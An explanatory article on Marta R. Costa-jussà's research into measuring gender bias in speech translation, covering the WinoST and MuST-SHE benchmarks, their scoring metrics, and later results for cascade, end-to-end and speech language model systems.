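# Marta R. Costa-jussà on Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation

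## Gender in speech translation and why Costa-jussà set out to measure it

Speech translation turns speech in one language into text or speech in another. A system that translates from English into Italian, Spanish or French has to add grammatical gender, which English mostly leaves unmarked, by making nouns, adjectives, articles or verb forms masculine or feminine. Marta R. Costa-jussà, a machine translation researcher formerly at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona and now at Meta, has built tests of whether such systems use the right gender when referring to people.

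*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with the sentence "I have become a student". In Italian, "become" is "diventato" if the speaker is a man and "diventata" if the speaker is a woman. Standard Italian has no neutral participle, so a translation system must choose between the two. Whether it can choose well depends on the information in the utterance.

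### Words, voice, or nothing

In "She has become a student", the pronoun is a content cue, a word in the utterance that reveals a person's gender, so only the feminine "diventata" is correct in Italian. In *Overview of the Shared Task on Machine Translation Gender Bias Evaluation*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2024) define gender bias as getting a person's gender wrong in translation when the source contains enough clues to infer it. In their example, "My doctor is very attentive to her patients' needs", translating "doctor" as masculine is a mistake.

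The sentence "I have become a student" has no word that indicates the speaker's gender, but a recording of it includes acoustic cues, such as pitch and resonance, that a system may associate with gender. Conti and colleagues count an output as biased when it contradicts a reference translation reflecting the gender the speaker identifies with. A system could therefore follow the voice consistently and still misgender a woman whose voice it associates with men.

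Researchers who study voice cues are reluctant to recommend using them. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) reports that models translate speakers' gender more accurately when they encode gender-related differences between voices, but it does not advocate this practice because the result may not match a speaker's gender identity. Conti and colleagues add that inferring gender from voice risks equating gender with sex. They prefer systems that people can control, for instance by specifying their pronouns or asking for a gender-neutral translation. High accuracy on a test of voice cues is therefore not clearly desirable.

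In "My friend has become a student", neither the words nor the speaker's voice indicates the friend's gender. "I have become a student" is just as ambiguous when typed. Either Italian form might be right, so a single masculine translation doesn't prove that the model is biased. Costa-jussà and colleagues make this point about "I didn't feel well, so I made an appointment with my doctor", saying that one would have to observe a model consistently choosing one gender over the other to conclude that it is biased. This kind of bias exists only as a pattern across many translations, so finding it requires a test with many sentences.

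Researchers usually find a masculine default, meaning that systems tend to produce masculine forms when the gender is unknown or when they fail to use the cue to it.

### Who pays for a masculine default

Using masculine forms for everyone by default may look neutral, but it gives men the right form without any effort and leaves women to correct the wrong one. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this difference in effort in *What the Harm?*. They asked 88 people, mostly professional translators along with some high-school students, to correct Google Translate's output from English into Italian, Spanish or German. For each sentence, one participant corrected the translation to make the people in it feminine, and another corrected it to make them masculine.

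Averaged over six set-ups of 250 sentences each, the feminine versions took 2 hours 27 minutes and the masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes. Participants had to change 221 of the 250 sentences to reach the feminine version, against 64 for the masculine. The results for professionals working into Italian also show how much depends on the cues in the source:

| English source sentences | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Sentences changed, feminine | Sentences changed, masculine |
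|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender stated in the sentence | 2 h 58 min | 2 h 11 min | 142 of 250 | 83 of 250 |
| First person, gender not stated | 2 h 33 min | 1 h 27 min | 226 of 250 | 58 of 250 |
| Wikipedia biographies, gender not stated | 2 h 38 min | 0 h 57 min | 243 of 250 | 70 of 250 |

The first-person sentences, which are the closest to "I have become a student", come from MuST-SHE, a benchmark that researchers at Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy built from recorded talks. A woman translating such sentences about herself would have to correct about nine in ten, while a man would have to correct fewer than one in four. The gap is considerably smaller, but still present, when the content of a sentence gives cues about gender.

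The study covered written translation, and its participants stood in for users rather than correcting texts about themselves. It is still the most concrete evidence available of the burden the default places on users. Savoldi and colleagues also found that their automatic bias scores did not accurately reflect the differences in effort, which is a caution for anyone who builds tests.

Researchers classify extra work for one group as an allocational harm, because that group gets a worse service. Conti and colleagues also describe a representational harm, in which genders other than the masculine disappear from the output. This affects gender non-conforming people as well as women, although Conti and colleagues, like most researchers in this field, compare only masculine and feminine forms.

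### Why only some systems can hear the speaker

How a system is built determines whether a speaker's voice can influence the translation. A cascade system first transcribes the speech and then translates the transcript. If a man and a woman both say "I have become a student", a perfect speech recogniser produces the same transcript for both. A translation model that always returns the same output for the same input will then misgender one of them. Better transcription would not help, because a transcript does not record the pitch of a voice.

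An end-to-end system, also called a direct system, translates from the audio without first producing a transcript. Its encoder turns the audio into an internal representation. Its decoder then produces the Italian words one at a time, based on that representation and the words it has already produced. The representation may preserve pitch and resonance, which can then affect the choice between "diventato" and "diventata". But a decoder that has learned a strong bias toward masculine forms may produce "diventato" whatever the audio contains.

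A cascade can get the speaker's gender from a tag instead of guessing it from the voice. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation* (Costa-jussà, Basta and Gállego, 2020) cites earlier work on text translation in which researchers added such a tag during training and got better translations. The tag could come from the user's own settings.

Researchers are still proposing cascades. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) present a text translation system for more than 1,600 languages and propose joining it to a large speech recogniser to translate speech on a scale nobody has managed before. In a plain cascade of that kind, the translation step would have only content cues to use.

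### Scripted sentences and natural recordings

Researchers collect test sentences in two main ways. They can build a challenge set by writing or choosing sentences that probe one specific weakness. They can also take recordings of people talking for their own purposes and annotate the places where the target language requires a gender.

A challenge set gives researchers control over the test sentences. They can change "he" to "she", leave the rest of the sentence alone, and attribute any change in the translation to the pronoun. They can also produce thousands of sentences with little effort and represent stereotypically male and female occupations, such as developer and hairdresser, equally. But they can't use the set to show how often the problem comes up in ordinary speech, because people don't talk in templates.

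Natural recordings have real speakers, each with a voice and a gender, and their gendered words include verbs like "become" and "grew" as well as occupations. But such recordings are scarce. Conti and colleagues took the terms in MuST-SHE that refer to the speaker and kept those their models had translated in one of the annotated forms, which left between 309 and 453 terms for each language and type of model. WinoST, the spoken challenge set that Costa-jussà built with Christine Basta and Gerard Gállego, has 3,888 recordings. In their paper on it, they described the two kinds of resource as complementary and conceded that a synthetic set can itself propagate stereotypes. That seems right, though a good score on one kind is weak evidence about the other.

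### From word vectors to spoken tests

Costa-jussà worked on gender bias in text before she studied it in speech. In 2019 she published a review of research on gender bias in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Her later papers cite this review for the view that the bias comes mainly from the models' training data.

In *Equalizing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation with Word Embeddings Techniques* (2019), Escudé Font and Costa-jussà tried to remove some of the gender bias from English-to-Spanish text translation. Word embeddings represent words as lists of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar numbers. Because embeddings reflect the texts they come from, an occupation can end up closer to "he" than to "she". A method that other researchers published in 2016 uses pairs such as "she" and "he" to find the direction in this space that corresponds to gender. It then sets the component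 of neutral words along that direction to zero, and adjusts the gendered pairs so that a neutral word is equally far from both members. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà used three types of embeddings in a translation model: untreated ones, ones treated with this method, and ones that confine gender to certain dimensions from the start.

They wrote a test to see whether any of this worked. Its roughly 1,000 sentences follow the pattern "I've known her for a long time, my friend works as an accounting clerk", with "him", "Mary" or "John" in place of "her", and with many different occupations. Spanish requires "amiga" for a female friend and "amigo" for a male one. The percentages below are the share of sentences in which the model got the gender right.

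Without pre-trained embeddings, the model produced "amiga" 99.8% of the time after "her" but only 69.5% of the time after "Mary". It correctly produced "amigo" after "John" 99.9% of the time. Using debiased embeddings in the encoder, which reads the English, raised the figure for "Mary" to 99.5%. Using embeddings that had not been debiased in the encoder lowered the figures to 2.6% for "her" and zero for "Mary". Yet using them in both the encoder and the decoder gave 100% and 90%, so the results depended heavily on where the embeddings were used, not only on whether they were debiased. The test also uses only one sentence pattern and one word, which is a narrow basis for calling a system fair.

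Costa-jussà and her co-authors also scored every model with BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. The model that never produced "amiga" after "Mary" scored 30.21, the model that almost always did scored 30.16, and the original model scored 29.78. This is the paper's most telling comparison, though they did not dwell on it, because anyone judging by BLEU alone would have slightly preferred the model that treated every Mary as a man.

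A year later, Costa-jussà had reason to doubt that data alone explains the bias. In *Gender Bias in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Costa-jussà, Escolano and colleagues (2020) trained models of different designs on the same data. One design used a single encoder and decoder for all languages, and another gave each language its own. They compared the two on WinoMT, a written challenge set by Stanovsky and colleagues with 3,888 sentences, each with one person whose gender the translation should get right. When the training languages included Russian, the model with separate encoders and decoders gave the correct gender for 57.9% of these people in Spanish and 65.5% in German, compared with 44.8% and 51.7% for the shared model. A system could reach about 46% by choosing the same gender nearly every time, so the shared model did no better than that in Spanish. The separate design had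 no such advantage in Russian, where every system did badly.

Costa-jussà also helped organise the field. Her paper with Escudé Font appeared at the first Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing, in Florence in August 2019, and she co-edited the workshop's proceedings. She was still co-editing them in 2024 and 2025, according to the ACL Anthology's page *Marta Costa-jussà*. In September 2020 she won a European Research Council grant of 1.5 million euros for work on translating text and voice, according to *Marta Ruiz Costa-Jussà, awarded with a Starting Grant from the ERC* (2020), an announcement by UPC's informatics faculty, FIB. By August 2024 she was listing her affiliation on papers as FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, and in March 2026 Alastruey and colleagues listed her as one of two technical leads of Omnilingual MT.

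In the abstract of a June 2020 talk, on Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Gender Bias and Natural Language Processing* (2020) page, Costa-jussà named two problems: stereotyped translations, and speech recognition that works less well for women than for men. The WinoST paper connects them in speech translation, which combines recognition with translation and so can inherit the biases of both. The field had no standard way of measuring these biases, and Costa-jussà and colleagues wrote that evaluation should be "an essential step towards mitigating them".

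This is a case for measuring bias before trying to reduce it, though Costa-jussà's own work in 2019 introduced a remedy and a test together. The BLEU scores from that year are probably the best argument for her position, since nobody could have told the remedy from the failure without the test. She and her co-authors did not expect measurement to be enough, and wrote that solving the problem would take long-term policies. They limited WinoST to content cues and excluded any bias arising from the speaker's own gender.

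## Scripted sentences read by one voice: the WinoST test

Costa-jussà and colleagues used only one speaker so that the speaker's gender would not vary. An American woman read every sentence of WinoMT, the written challenge set, producing 3,888 recordings that last about six hours in total. The team released the recordings and matching text as *WinoST* on October 27, 2020, under a licence that forbids using the audio to imitate the reader's voice. They described the set in a preprint that year and published the final version of the paper in June 2022 in the proceedings of LREC, a conference on language resources.

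Each recording matches a line of WinoMT, so researchers can score a speech translation system the same way they score a text system. Any flaws in WinoMT's scoring also affect these results.

### How a translation gets its score

In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer (2019) built WinoMT by combining two English test sets, Winogender and WinoBias. Other researchers had written these for coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. Each sentence mentions two people only by their roles and has a pronoun that refers to one of them. Human readers agree on which one about 95% of the time.

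Take "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." According to the annotation, "she" is the developer, so the developer should be feminine in translation. Scoring a Spanish translation takes four steps:

1. The system translates the sentence. Suppose it produces "El desarrollador discutió con la diseñadora porque no le gustaba el diseño."
2. An alignment program matches the English words to the Spanish ones, using patterns it has learned from all of the system's translations. It pairs "the developer" with "el desarrollador".
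3. A tool for grammatical analysis reads the gender of that noun, which here is masculine.
4. The scoring script compares this with the annotation. The developer should be feminine, so the translation is wrong. "La desarrolladora" would have been right.

The rest of the sentence, including the gender of the designer, doesn't affect the score. Saunders and Byrne (2020) point out in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* that WinoMT has no reference translations, so it can't be used to measure translation quality with BLEU.

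A weak system often gets the noun itself wrong. Stanovsky and colleagues define accuracy as the percentage of instances in which the translation has the correct gender, and they give no separate rule for a noun that the system drops or mistranslates, or that the alignment program fails to match. Their code's instructions use the complete file of 3,888 sentences for the general score, so a missing noun presumably counts as a failure, just as a wrong gender does. A mistranslated noun could even count as a success if the wrong word happened to have the right gender. WinoMT does not measure coverage, the share of annotated words that a system produces in either gender. Such a measure would help to separate bad translation from bias.

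Stanovsky and colleagues checked how much noise their method adds. Native speakers marked the gender in 100 sampled translations for each system and language, giving 9,600 annotations. The automatic method agreed with these 87% of the time on average, and the annotators agreed with each other 90% of the time. Some errors come from the languages themselves. French and Italian shorten the article to "l'" before a vowel, which hides the gender, and some nouns, such as the Spanish "sastre" (tailor), have only one form. The result is respectable, but it comes from text systems, and alignment may well work less reliably on the more garbled output of a weak speech system.

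### Accuracy and the two gaps

Of the 3,888 sentences, 1,826 have a male answer, 1,822 a female one and 240 a neutral one. Costa-jussà and colleagues report in their paper on multilingual models that 1,584 of the sentences are pro-stereotypical, 1,584 are anti-stereotypical and 720 are neither. A male developer or a female hairdresser is pro-stereotypical, and a female developer or a male hairdresser is anti-stereotypical. The classification relies on US labour statistics about who does which job.

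Besides accuracy, researchers report two gaps, ΔG and ΔS. ΔG is the F1 score for masculine entities minus the F1 score for feminine ones. F1 combines recall (R) and precision (P) as 2PR / (P + R). For feminine entities, recall is the share of people who should be feminine that the system made feminine, and precision is the share of people it made feminine who should have been. ΔS is the score on pro-stereotypical sentences minus the score on anti-stereotypical ones. The WinoST paper uses accuracy for ΔS, whereas Stanovsky and colleagues used F1.

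Suppose a test has 100 sentences about men and 100 about women, with half of each group pro-stereotypical. A system gets the gender right for 90 of the men and 40 of the women, and gives the rest the opposite gender. Its accuracy is 130 out of 200, or 65%. It produced 150 masculine forms, of which 90 are right, so masculine precision is 60%, recall is 90% and F1 is 72. It produced 50 feminine forms, of which 40 are right, so feminine precision is 80%, recall is 40% and F1 is 53.3. ΔG is the difference between the two F1 scores, 18.7. If 75 of the correct answers are on the 100 pro-stereotypical sentences and 55 are on the 100 anti-stereotypical ones, ΔS is 20.

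Here is how that system compares with two much cruder ones:

| Imaginary system | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system above | 65% | 18.7 | 20 |
| Makes everyone masculine | 50% | 66.7 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 0 | 0 |

A system that translates everyone as masculine gets a perfect ΔS, because its choice of gender doesn't depend on stereotypes. A system that picks genders at random gets a perfect score on both gaps. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if accuracy is high. Saunders and Byrne note that large negative gaps are no better than large positive ones, since they mean that a system favours women or anti-stereotypical roles.

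### The first results

Costa-jussà and colleagues tested the S-Transformer, an end-to-end model, in four languages, training it on MuST-C, a collection of TED talks with transcripts and translations. The model receives a spectrogram, which shows the sound's energy at each frequency over time. Its first layers detect local patterns and compress the input, and later layers relate distant parts of the utterance to each other. The researchers first trained the encoder to transcribe English, a common way to improve such models, and then trained the full model to translate.

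The BLEU scores below measure general translation quality on MuST-C, and the other columns come from WinoST. Accuracy is the share of all instances with the correct gender.

| Target language | BLEU | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 17.8 | 51.0% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Spanish | 21.9 | 45.2% | 25.7 | 12.3 |
| French | 28.2 | 43.2% | 13.7 | 14.5 |
| Italian | 18.3 | 37.3% | 23.6 | 5.6 |

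The paper's text gives 25.7 as the Spanish ΔS, but the table lists it as the Spanish ΔG. French therefore had the largest stereotype gap, not Spanish.

A system that translated every person as masculine would get 1,826 of the 3,888 sentences right, or 47%. The S-Transformer did better than that only in German, and only slightly. Its gaps in German are tiny, but assigning gender at random would produce similar gaps, so they don't necessarily show fairness.

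The Italian score of 37.3% is odd for a different reason. It is lower than a model would get by giving every noun the same gender, as long as the tool could read that gender. Many nouns were probably missing, translated as something else or in a form whose gender the tool couldn't read. All four commercial text systems that Stanovsky and colleagues tested in Italian also scored below 47%, which suggests that the scoring is partly responsible. Italian accuracy on this test is probably a poor guide to how biased a system is.

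Reading through the output, Costa-jussà and colleagues found that "developer" was always masculine in Italian and French, and "physician" always masculine in Spanish and Italian. In those languages, the translation was therefore wrong whenever the pronoun showed that the person in the job was a woman. The researchers also wrote that "nurse" was always feminine in Spanish, but this is too strong, because one of their own examples has "el enfermero", a male nurse.

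### Is speech to blame?

Costa-jussà and colleagues compared their speech model with the best commercial text systems in the WinoMT paper and found it much less accurate. In the abstract of their first preprint, they reported that gender accuracy was "more than 23% lower" in speech translation than in text translation, but they left that figure out of the final version's abstract.

Dropping it was the right decision. The difference is 23.1 percentage points in German, but 20.4 in French, 14.2 in Spanish and only 5.1 in Italian. As a share of the text systems' scores, the difference is over 23% in three of the languages but 12% in Italian.

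The choice of opponent matters even more. The best commercial score comes from a different company's system depending on the language, and the weakest commercial system did about as badly as the speech model:

| Target language | S-Transformer, from speech | Best commercial system, from text | SYSTRAN, from text | Research model, from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 51.0% | 74.1% (Microsoft) | 48.6% | 52.5% |
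| Spanish | 45.2% | 59.4% (Amazon) | 45.6% | not tested |
| French | 43.2% | 63.6% (Google) | 45.0% | 49.4% |
| Italian | 37.3% | 42.4% (Amazon) | 38.9% | not tested |

SYSTRAN translated from clean text, but it beat the S-Transformer speech model by at most two points in any language and did worse in German. The text systems differ from each other by more than SYSTRAN differs from the speech model, so the comparison can't show that speech itself causes the problem. Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge that speech translation is harder and that their system's overall quality was lower, and they suggest that lower quality brings more bias. Isolating the effect of speech would require training a text model on transcripts of the same talks and testing it on the same sentences.

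They also noted that the speech model had smaller gaps than some text systems. In German, its ΔS was 1.5, while the lowest for any commercial system with a competitive accuracy was 12.5. That small gap isn't much of an achievement, because the speech model was right only about half the time. Microsoft's German system had the largest ΔS of the four, 30.2, but also by far the best accuracy, 74%. A 30-point gap around that accuracy would leave it at roughly 60% on anti-stereotypical sentences, still better than the speech model did overall.

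### Does the recogniser catch the pronoun?

A speech system could also misgender the developer because it misheard "she" as "he". To check for this, Costa-jussà and colleagues ran WinoST through the speech recogniser with the lowest error rate of those they had trained. Its overall accuracy was 74.5%, a figure that includes 680 misspelled professions. After setting those aside, they report 98.72% accuracy on pronouns. Subtracting the 680 cases doesn't account for the difference between the two percentages, so it is best to treat them as separate measurements.

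The recogniser therefore almost always correctly transcribed the word that reveals the person's gender. The preprint concluded that speech recognition can show gender bias arising from context, and the final version changed this to "a little gender bias", which fits the numbers better. The check cannot show whether recognition works worse for women than for men, because every recording has the same speaker.

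If the system recognizes the pronoun correctly, the failure probably comes later, when it has to connect the pronoun to the right noun. In a text example from Stanovsky and colleagues, Google Translate turned "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen" into a Spanish sentence with the correct feminine pronoun, "ella", but a male baker, "el panadero". When they changed "the baker" to "the pretty baker", it produced the feminine "la panadera". Adding "pretty" or "handsome" throughout the set raised Google's Spanish accuracy from 53.1% to 63.5%. The system made better use of a stereotyped adjective next to the noun than of a pronoun further away.

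### What a single reader leaves out

Costa-jussà and colleagues accept that scripted sentences are artificial because scripting gives them control. They acknowledge that they treat gender as binary, and they say that non-binary gender and racial bias need their own benchmarks. For future work, they propose using real-life examples from several speakers and studying whether a speaker's accent affects the translation and whether better speech recognition goes with better gender accuracy. Stanovsky and colleagues add that a set of WinoMT's size would be easy to overfit, so a developer could tune a system to do well on these sentences without making it fairer elsewhere.

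Because one woman reads every sentence, a difference in results between the "he" and "she" sentences can't come from a difference between speakers. But an end-to-end system, unlike a cascade, translates directly from the audio, so her voice could nudge it toward feminine forms throughout the test. There is no male reading to compare with hers.

### Later tests on language models

Researchers have since used WinoST to test much stronger systems. In *Listen and Speak Fairly*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) used a subset of it to compare three kinds of system: Meta's dedicated translation model SeamlessM4T v2, cascades that pass transcripts from the recogniser Whisper to a large language model, and speech language models, which feed audio directly into a language model. They tested the same four target languages, but because they used only a subset, small differences from the 2020 scores mean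 little.

The cascade with OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most accurate in every language, at 81.0% in German, 80.2% in Spanish, 77.0% in French and 65.5% in Italian. This was higher than the best commercial text scores from 2019, even though the sentences arrived as speech. The Spanish results show how differently the other systems behaved:

| System | Accuracy, Spanish | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper + GPT-4o | 80.2% | 4.4 | 4.7 |
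| Whisper + Vicuna 7B | 68.2% | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 62.0% | 13.4 | 4.9 |
| SALMONN 7B | 54.5% | 36.4 | 5.3 |

SALMONN 7B is a speech language model built on Vicuna 7B, so these two rows compare one language model with and without direct access to the audio. The version with direct access was less accurate and had a far larger gap between men and women, but its stereotype gap was half the size. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in the other speech language models and concluded that they rely less on stereotypes but lose accuracy, especially for feminine words. But a system that translates nearly everyone as masculine will also have a large ΔG and a small ΔS, so these models may have replaced stereotypes with a stronger masculine default.

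Lin and colleagues also used WinoST recordings to ask systems directly whom a pronoun refers to. On the harder sentences, which require world knowledge, the GPT-4o cascade had an F1 of 72.2 when the answer fitted the stereotype and 58.7 when it didn't. This gap was much wider than the cascade's gap in translation, which is one reason Lin and colleagues recommend using more than one kind of test.

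The most informative use of WinoST so far is by Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025), in *Hearing to Translate*, whose co-authors include Gállego. They tested 22 systems and combined each of four speech recognisers with each of three language models, which comes close to the controlled comparison missing from the 2020 experiment. Their measure is the difference between masculine and feminine F1 as a percentage of masculine F1, so it isn't the same as ΔG. The imaginary system with F1 scores of 72 and 53.3 would have a gap of 26 on this scale. These are the averages for German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese:

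| Recogniser | With Aya Expanse | With Gemma 3 | With Tower+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 17.8 | 26.1 | −3.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 19.0 | 26.5 | −3.1 |
| Canary | 17.7 | 25.7 | −4.0 |
| OWSM | 18.9 | 25.2 | −4.2 |

Changing the language model moves the gap by about 30 points, compared with little more than one for changing the recogniser. This is strong evidence that in a cascade the bias on these sentences comes from the translation step, as the pronoun check in 2020 had suggested. Replacing the language model is therefore a better first step for reducing the bias than replacing the recogniser.

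Systems that translate directly from audio varied just as widely. SeamlessM4T had a gap of 30.9 when it translated the audio itself, compared with −3.1 when it only transcribed the audio for Tower+ to translate. Among the speech language models, Voxtral had a gap of 8.6 and Phi-4-Multimodal had a gap of 65.8. When the cue is in the words, a system with access to the audio can have either a small gap or a large one.

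Papi and colleagues also found that systems with a larger gender gap tended to have a larger stereotype gap, with a correlation of 0.54. The Tower+ cascades were close to zero on both. Random guessing would also produce gaps near zero, but it is an unlikely explanation because these cascades were among the better systems at translating general speech.

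## Recorded talks: MuST-SHE and the effect of the speaker's voice

One person reads every sentence in WinoST, so it can't be used to test whether a system treats men and women differently when they talk about themselves. MuST-SHE allows that test because its sentences come from TED talks by 273 people. Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues released it in *Gender in Danger?* (2020), a few months before WinoST. They wanted to know whether systems that translate from audio get the speaker's gender right more often than systems that translate only from a transcript.

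### What the benchmark contains

MuST-SHE has 1,062 segments for translation into Italian and 1,074 for French, and the team finished a Spanish section in April 2020. Each segment is a short piece of audio with its English transcript and a human translation. To find the segments, Bentivogli and colleagues searched the TED talks in MuST-C for patterns of gender agreement and for more than 1,000 occupation names. They checked the results by hand and kept roughly equal numbers of masculine and feminine cases.

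In Category 1, speakers talk about themselves, and their voice is the only clue to their gender. When a woman says "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", the Italian should be "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai". In Category 2, the words themselves show the gender. One man talks about a woman meeting "two of her dearest friends, these older women", so the Italian should be "amiche", not "amici". In about half of the Category 2 segments, the speaker and the person described have different genders, so a system that always relied on the voice would get these wrong.

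Every segment also has a deliberately wrong translation, which differs from the correct one only in the gender of the annotated words, for example "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai" instead of "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai". Comparing a system's output with both versions separates its handling of gender from its general quality. In Italian, a cascade system scored 24.1 BLEU against the correct translations and an end-to-end system scored 21.5. Both scored about 1.8 points lower against the wrong translations, so the cascade's higher BLEU score did not reflect better handling of gender. The comparison is still not very sensitive, because only about 2,000 of the benchmark's 30,000 words carry the relevant gender marking.

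### Coverage and gender accuracy

Bentivogli and colleagues therefore also reported the share of all annotated words that a system produced in the correct gender and the share it produced in the wrong one. The first share can be low because the system used the wrong gender or because it used a different word. If the reference has "stata" ("been"), a system that writes "stato" has misgendered the speaker, while a system that writes "andata" ("gone") has chosen another verb.

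*Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) splits the score into coverage, which WinoMT does not measure, and gender accuracy. Gender accuracy is the percentage of words produced in either gender that are in the correct one. If it is below 50%, the system chooses the wrong gender more often than the right one.

Gaido and colleagues read the output of three systems for 100 segments and found that about a third of the cases outside coverage, which aren't scored, were bad translations. The rest were fluent alternatives, such as "selezionata" where the reference had "eletta" for "elected". According to *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, gendered synonyms like this one follow the same accuracy pattern as the scored words, so leaving them out probably doesn't distort the result much.

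### Women speaking about themselves

Bentivogli and colleagues tested an end-to-end S-Transformer, the architecture Costa-jussà later evaluated with WinoST. They compared it with a cascade, and with the same cascade after tagging each transcript with the speaker's gender. The table shows their Category 1 results for Italian. The second and third columns are shares of all annotated words, and the last two are shares of covered words.

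| System | Women: correct form | Women: wrong form | Women: gender accuracy | Men: gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 26.7% | 27.2% | 50% | 87% |
| Cascade | 15.9% | 34.5% | 32% | 77% |
| Cascade told the gender | 43.0% | 10.4% | 81% | 94% |

Coverage was similar for all three systems, between 50% and 54% for women, so the differences in accuracy come from gender, not from how many words each system produced. The French results are in the same order, with 46%, 35% and 88% for women.

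Comparing how often each system used feminine forms for women and for men shows how much the voice contributed. The end-to-end system used them for 50% of the covered words when a woman was speaking and 13% when a man was, a difference of 37 points. The plain cascade can't use the speaker's voice to choose gender, but it still had a difference of 8 points, presumably because the men and women in the talks say different things. Most of the end-to-end system's 37 points must therefore come from the audio, though it still used feminine forms for women only half the time.

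The ranking reversed for women in Category 2, where the content of the speech shows a person's gender. The cascade's gender accuracy in Italian was 76%, and the end-to-end system's was 66%. Bentivogli and colleagues attribute this to the cascade having been trained on far more text.

Better cascade systems are still less accurate on gender when the speaker is a woman talking about herself than when the speaker is a man. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2024), in *FBK@IWSLT Test Suites Task*, tested 13 cascade systems on a new German section with 200 segments. When the content of the segment indicated gender, all 13 had a gender accuracy of at least 85% for feminine words. For women speaking about themselves, seven were below 50%. The section has only 35 such words, and the best score, 68%, is 15 correct out of 22 covered words, so the ranking of individual systems means little. However, all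 13 were more accurate for men.

### MuST-SHE and WinoST compared

The two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | MuST-SHE | WinoST |
|---|---|---|
| Cues tested | Voice cues and content cues | Content cues |
| Sentences | Taken from TED talks | Scripted, about people in two roles |
| Size | About 1,000 segments and 2,000 annotated words per language | 3,888 recordings with one scored person each |
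| Target languages | Italian, French, Spanish and a little German | Any with a suitable tool for grammatical analysis |
| Words scored | Nouns, adjectives, verbs, articles and others | One noun per sentence |
| Scoring | Matches output to correct and wrong forms, with coverage reported separately | Aligns words automatically and reads the noun's gender |
| Speakers | 273 men and women | One woman |

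The scoring method alone can make the same kind of model look very different. In Italian, the S-Transformer gave the correct gender for 37.3% of all the people in WinoST. It did not do much better in Category 2 of MuST-SHE, where it correctly produced 40.6% of all annotated feminine words and 53.9% of the masculine ones. But its gender accuracy, which leaves out the words it never produced, was 66% for feminine words and 83% for masculine ones. The two versions of the model had different training data, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows that WinoST and MuST-SHE scores can't be compared without checking their denominators.

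In the WinoST paper, Costa-jussà and colleagues called the two kinds of test complementary and credited only MuST-SHE with testing bias related to the speaker's voice. Bentivogli and colleagues had been more critical of artificial tests, writing that they give a limited view of the problem and "may force unreliable conclusions". Their examples included WinoMT and the 2019 test by Escudé Font and Costa-jussà.

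The objection is right about variety, but MuST-SHE lacks the control of a scripted test, and this probably caused the cascade's 8-point difference. It also isn't a sample of everyday speech, because TED talks are rehearsed and the team deliberately balanced the genders.

### How the voice affects a translation

MuST-SHE shows that a speaker's voice can influence grammatical gender in the translation, but not how. In a study published at LREC in May 2026, Conti and colleagues looked inside two kinds of end-to-end model, a Transformer and a set of Conformers. Both kinds were trained only on MuST-C, so the researchers could check every translation against the training data.

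They began with the usual explanation, that models copy the imbalance in their data. On average, masculine forms made up 68% to 71% of the training examples of the words they studied. A model that copied these frequencies word by word would give each word its more common gender, but of the 152 feminine words the Transformer produced in Italian, 140 were the rarer form in the training data. It had instead learned a general preference for masculine forms.

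Conti and colleagues measured that preference by replacing the encoder's output with zeros, so the decoder had to predict each word from the preceding words, without the audio. They then divided the probability of the masculine form by the combined probability of both forms, so 0.5 means no preference. The Transformer's decoder averaged between 0.74 and 0.81, depending on the language, a stronger masculine skew than in the data.

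The audio can override the decoder's preference. In one example, the decoder alone gave the masculine "diventato" a preference of 0.85, but with a woman's voice as input, the full model gave the feminine "diventata" a preference of 0.99. In Italian, 106 of the Transformer's 152 feminine words went against the decoder's preference.

The Conformers' decoders had a weaker masculine bias (0.63 to 0.64), yet these models were much worse for women. Their gender accuracy for feminine words was 39% to 50%, compared with 77% to 81% for the Transformer, because they relied more on their decoders and less on the audio. Reducing a decoder's bias may therefore achieve little if the model doesn't also use the audio to choose the gender.

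To find the cue in the audio, Conti and colleagues repeatedly altered small regions of the spectrogram and scored each region by how the changes affected the probability of the feminine form relative to the masculine. They then hid the highest-scoring regions. Hiding between 1% and 20% of them reversed the gender in 37% to 47% of cases. The researchers concentrated on these cases because the regions demonstrably caused the choice of gender in them.

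In the Transformer, "I" was the most influential word in 36% to 46% of the reversed cases. "I" has no gender in English, but it refers to the speaker and is recorded in the speaker's voice. The model seems to use it much as a text system uses "she", both to link "become" to a person and as a cue to that person's gender.

Pitch was a secondary cue, although earlier researchers had assumed it was the main one. The highest scores were in the range of the first two formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels and also vary between speakers. Nearly all the reversed cases still involved at least one region in the pitch range, but changing only the pitch of a recording would probably not hide a speaker's gender from these models.

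Feminine choices also depended more on the audio than masculine ones. Hiding the influential regions reversed the gender of 52% to 67% of the Transformer's feminine words but only 19% to 25% of its masculine ones. Masculine forms depend little on the recording because the decoder already tends to produce them.

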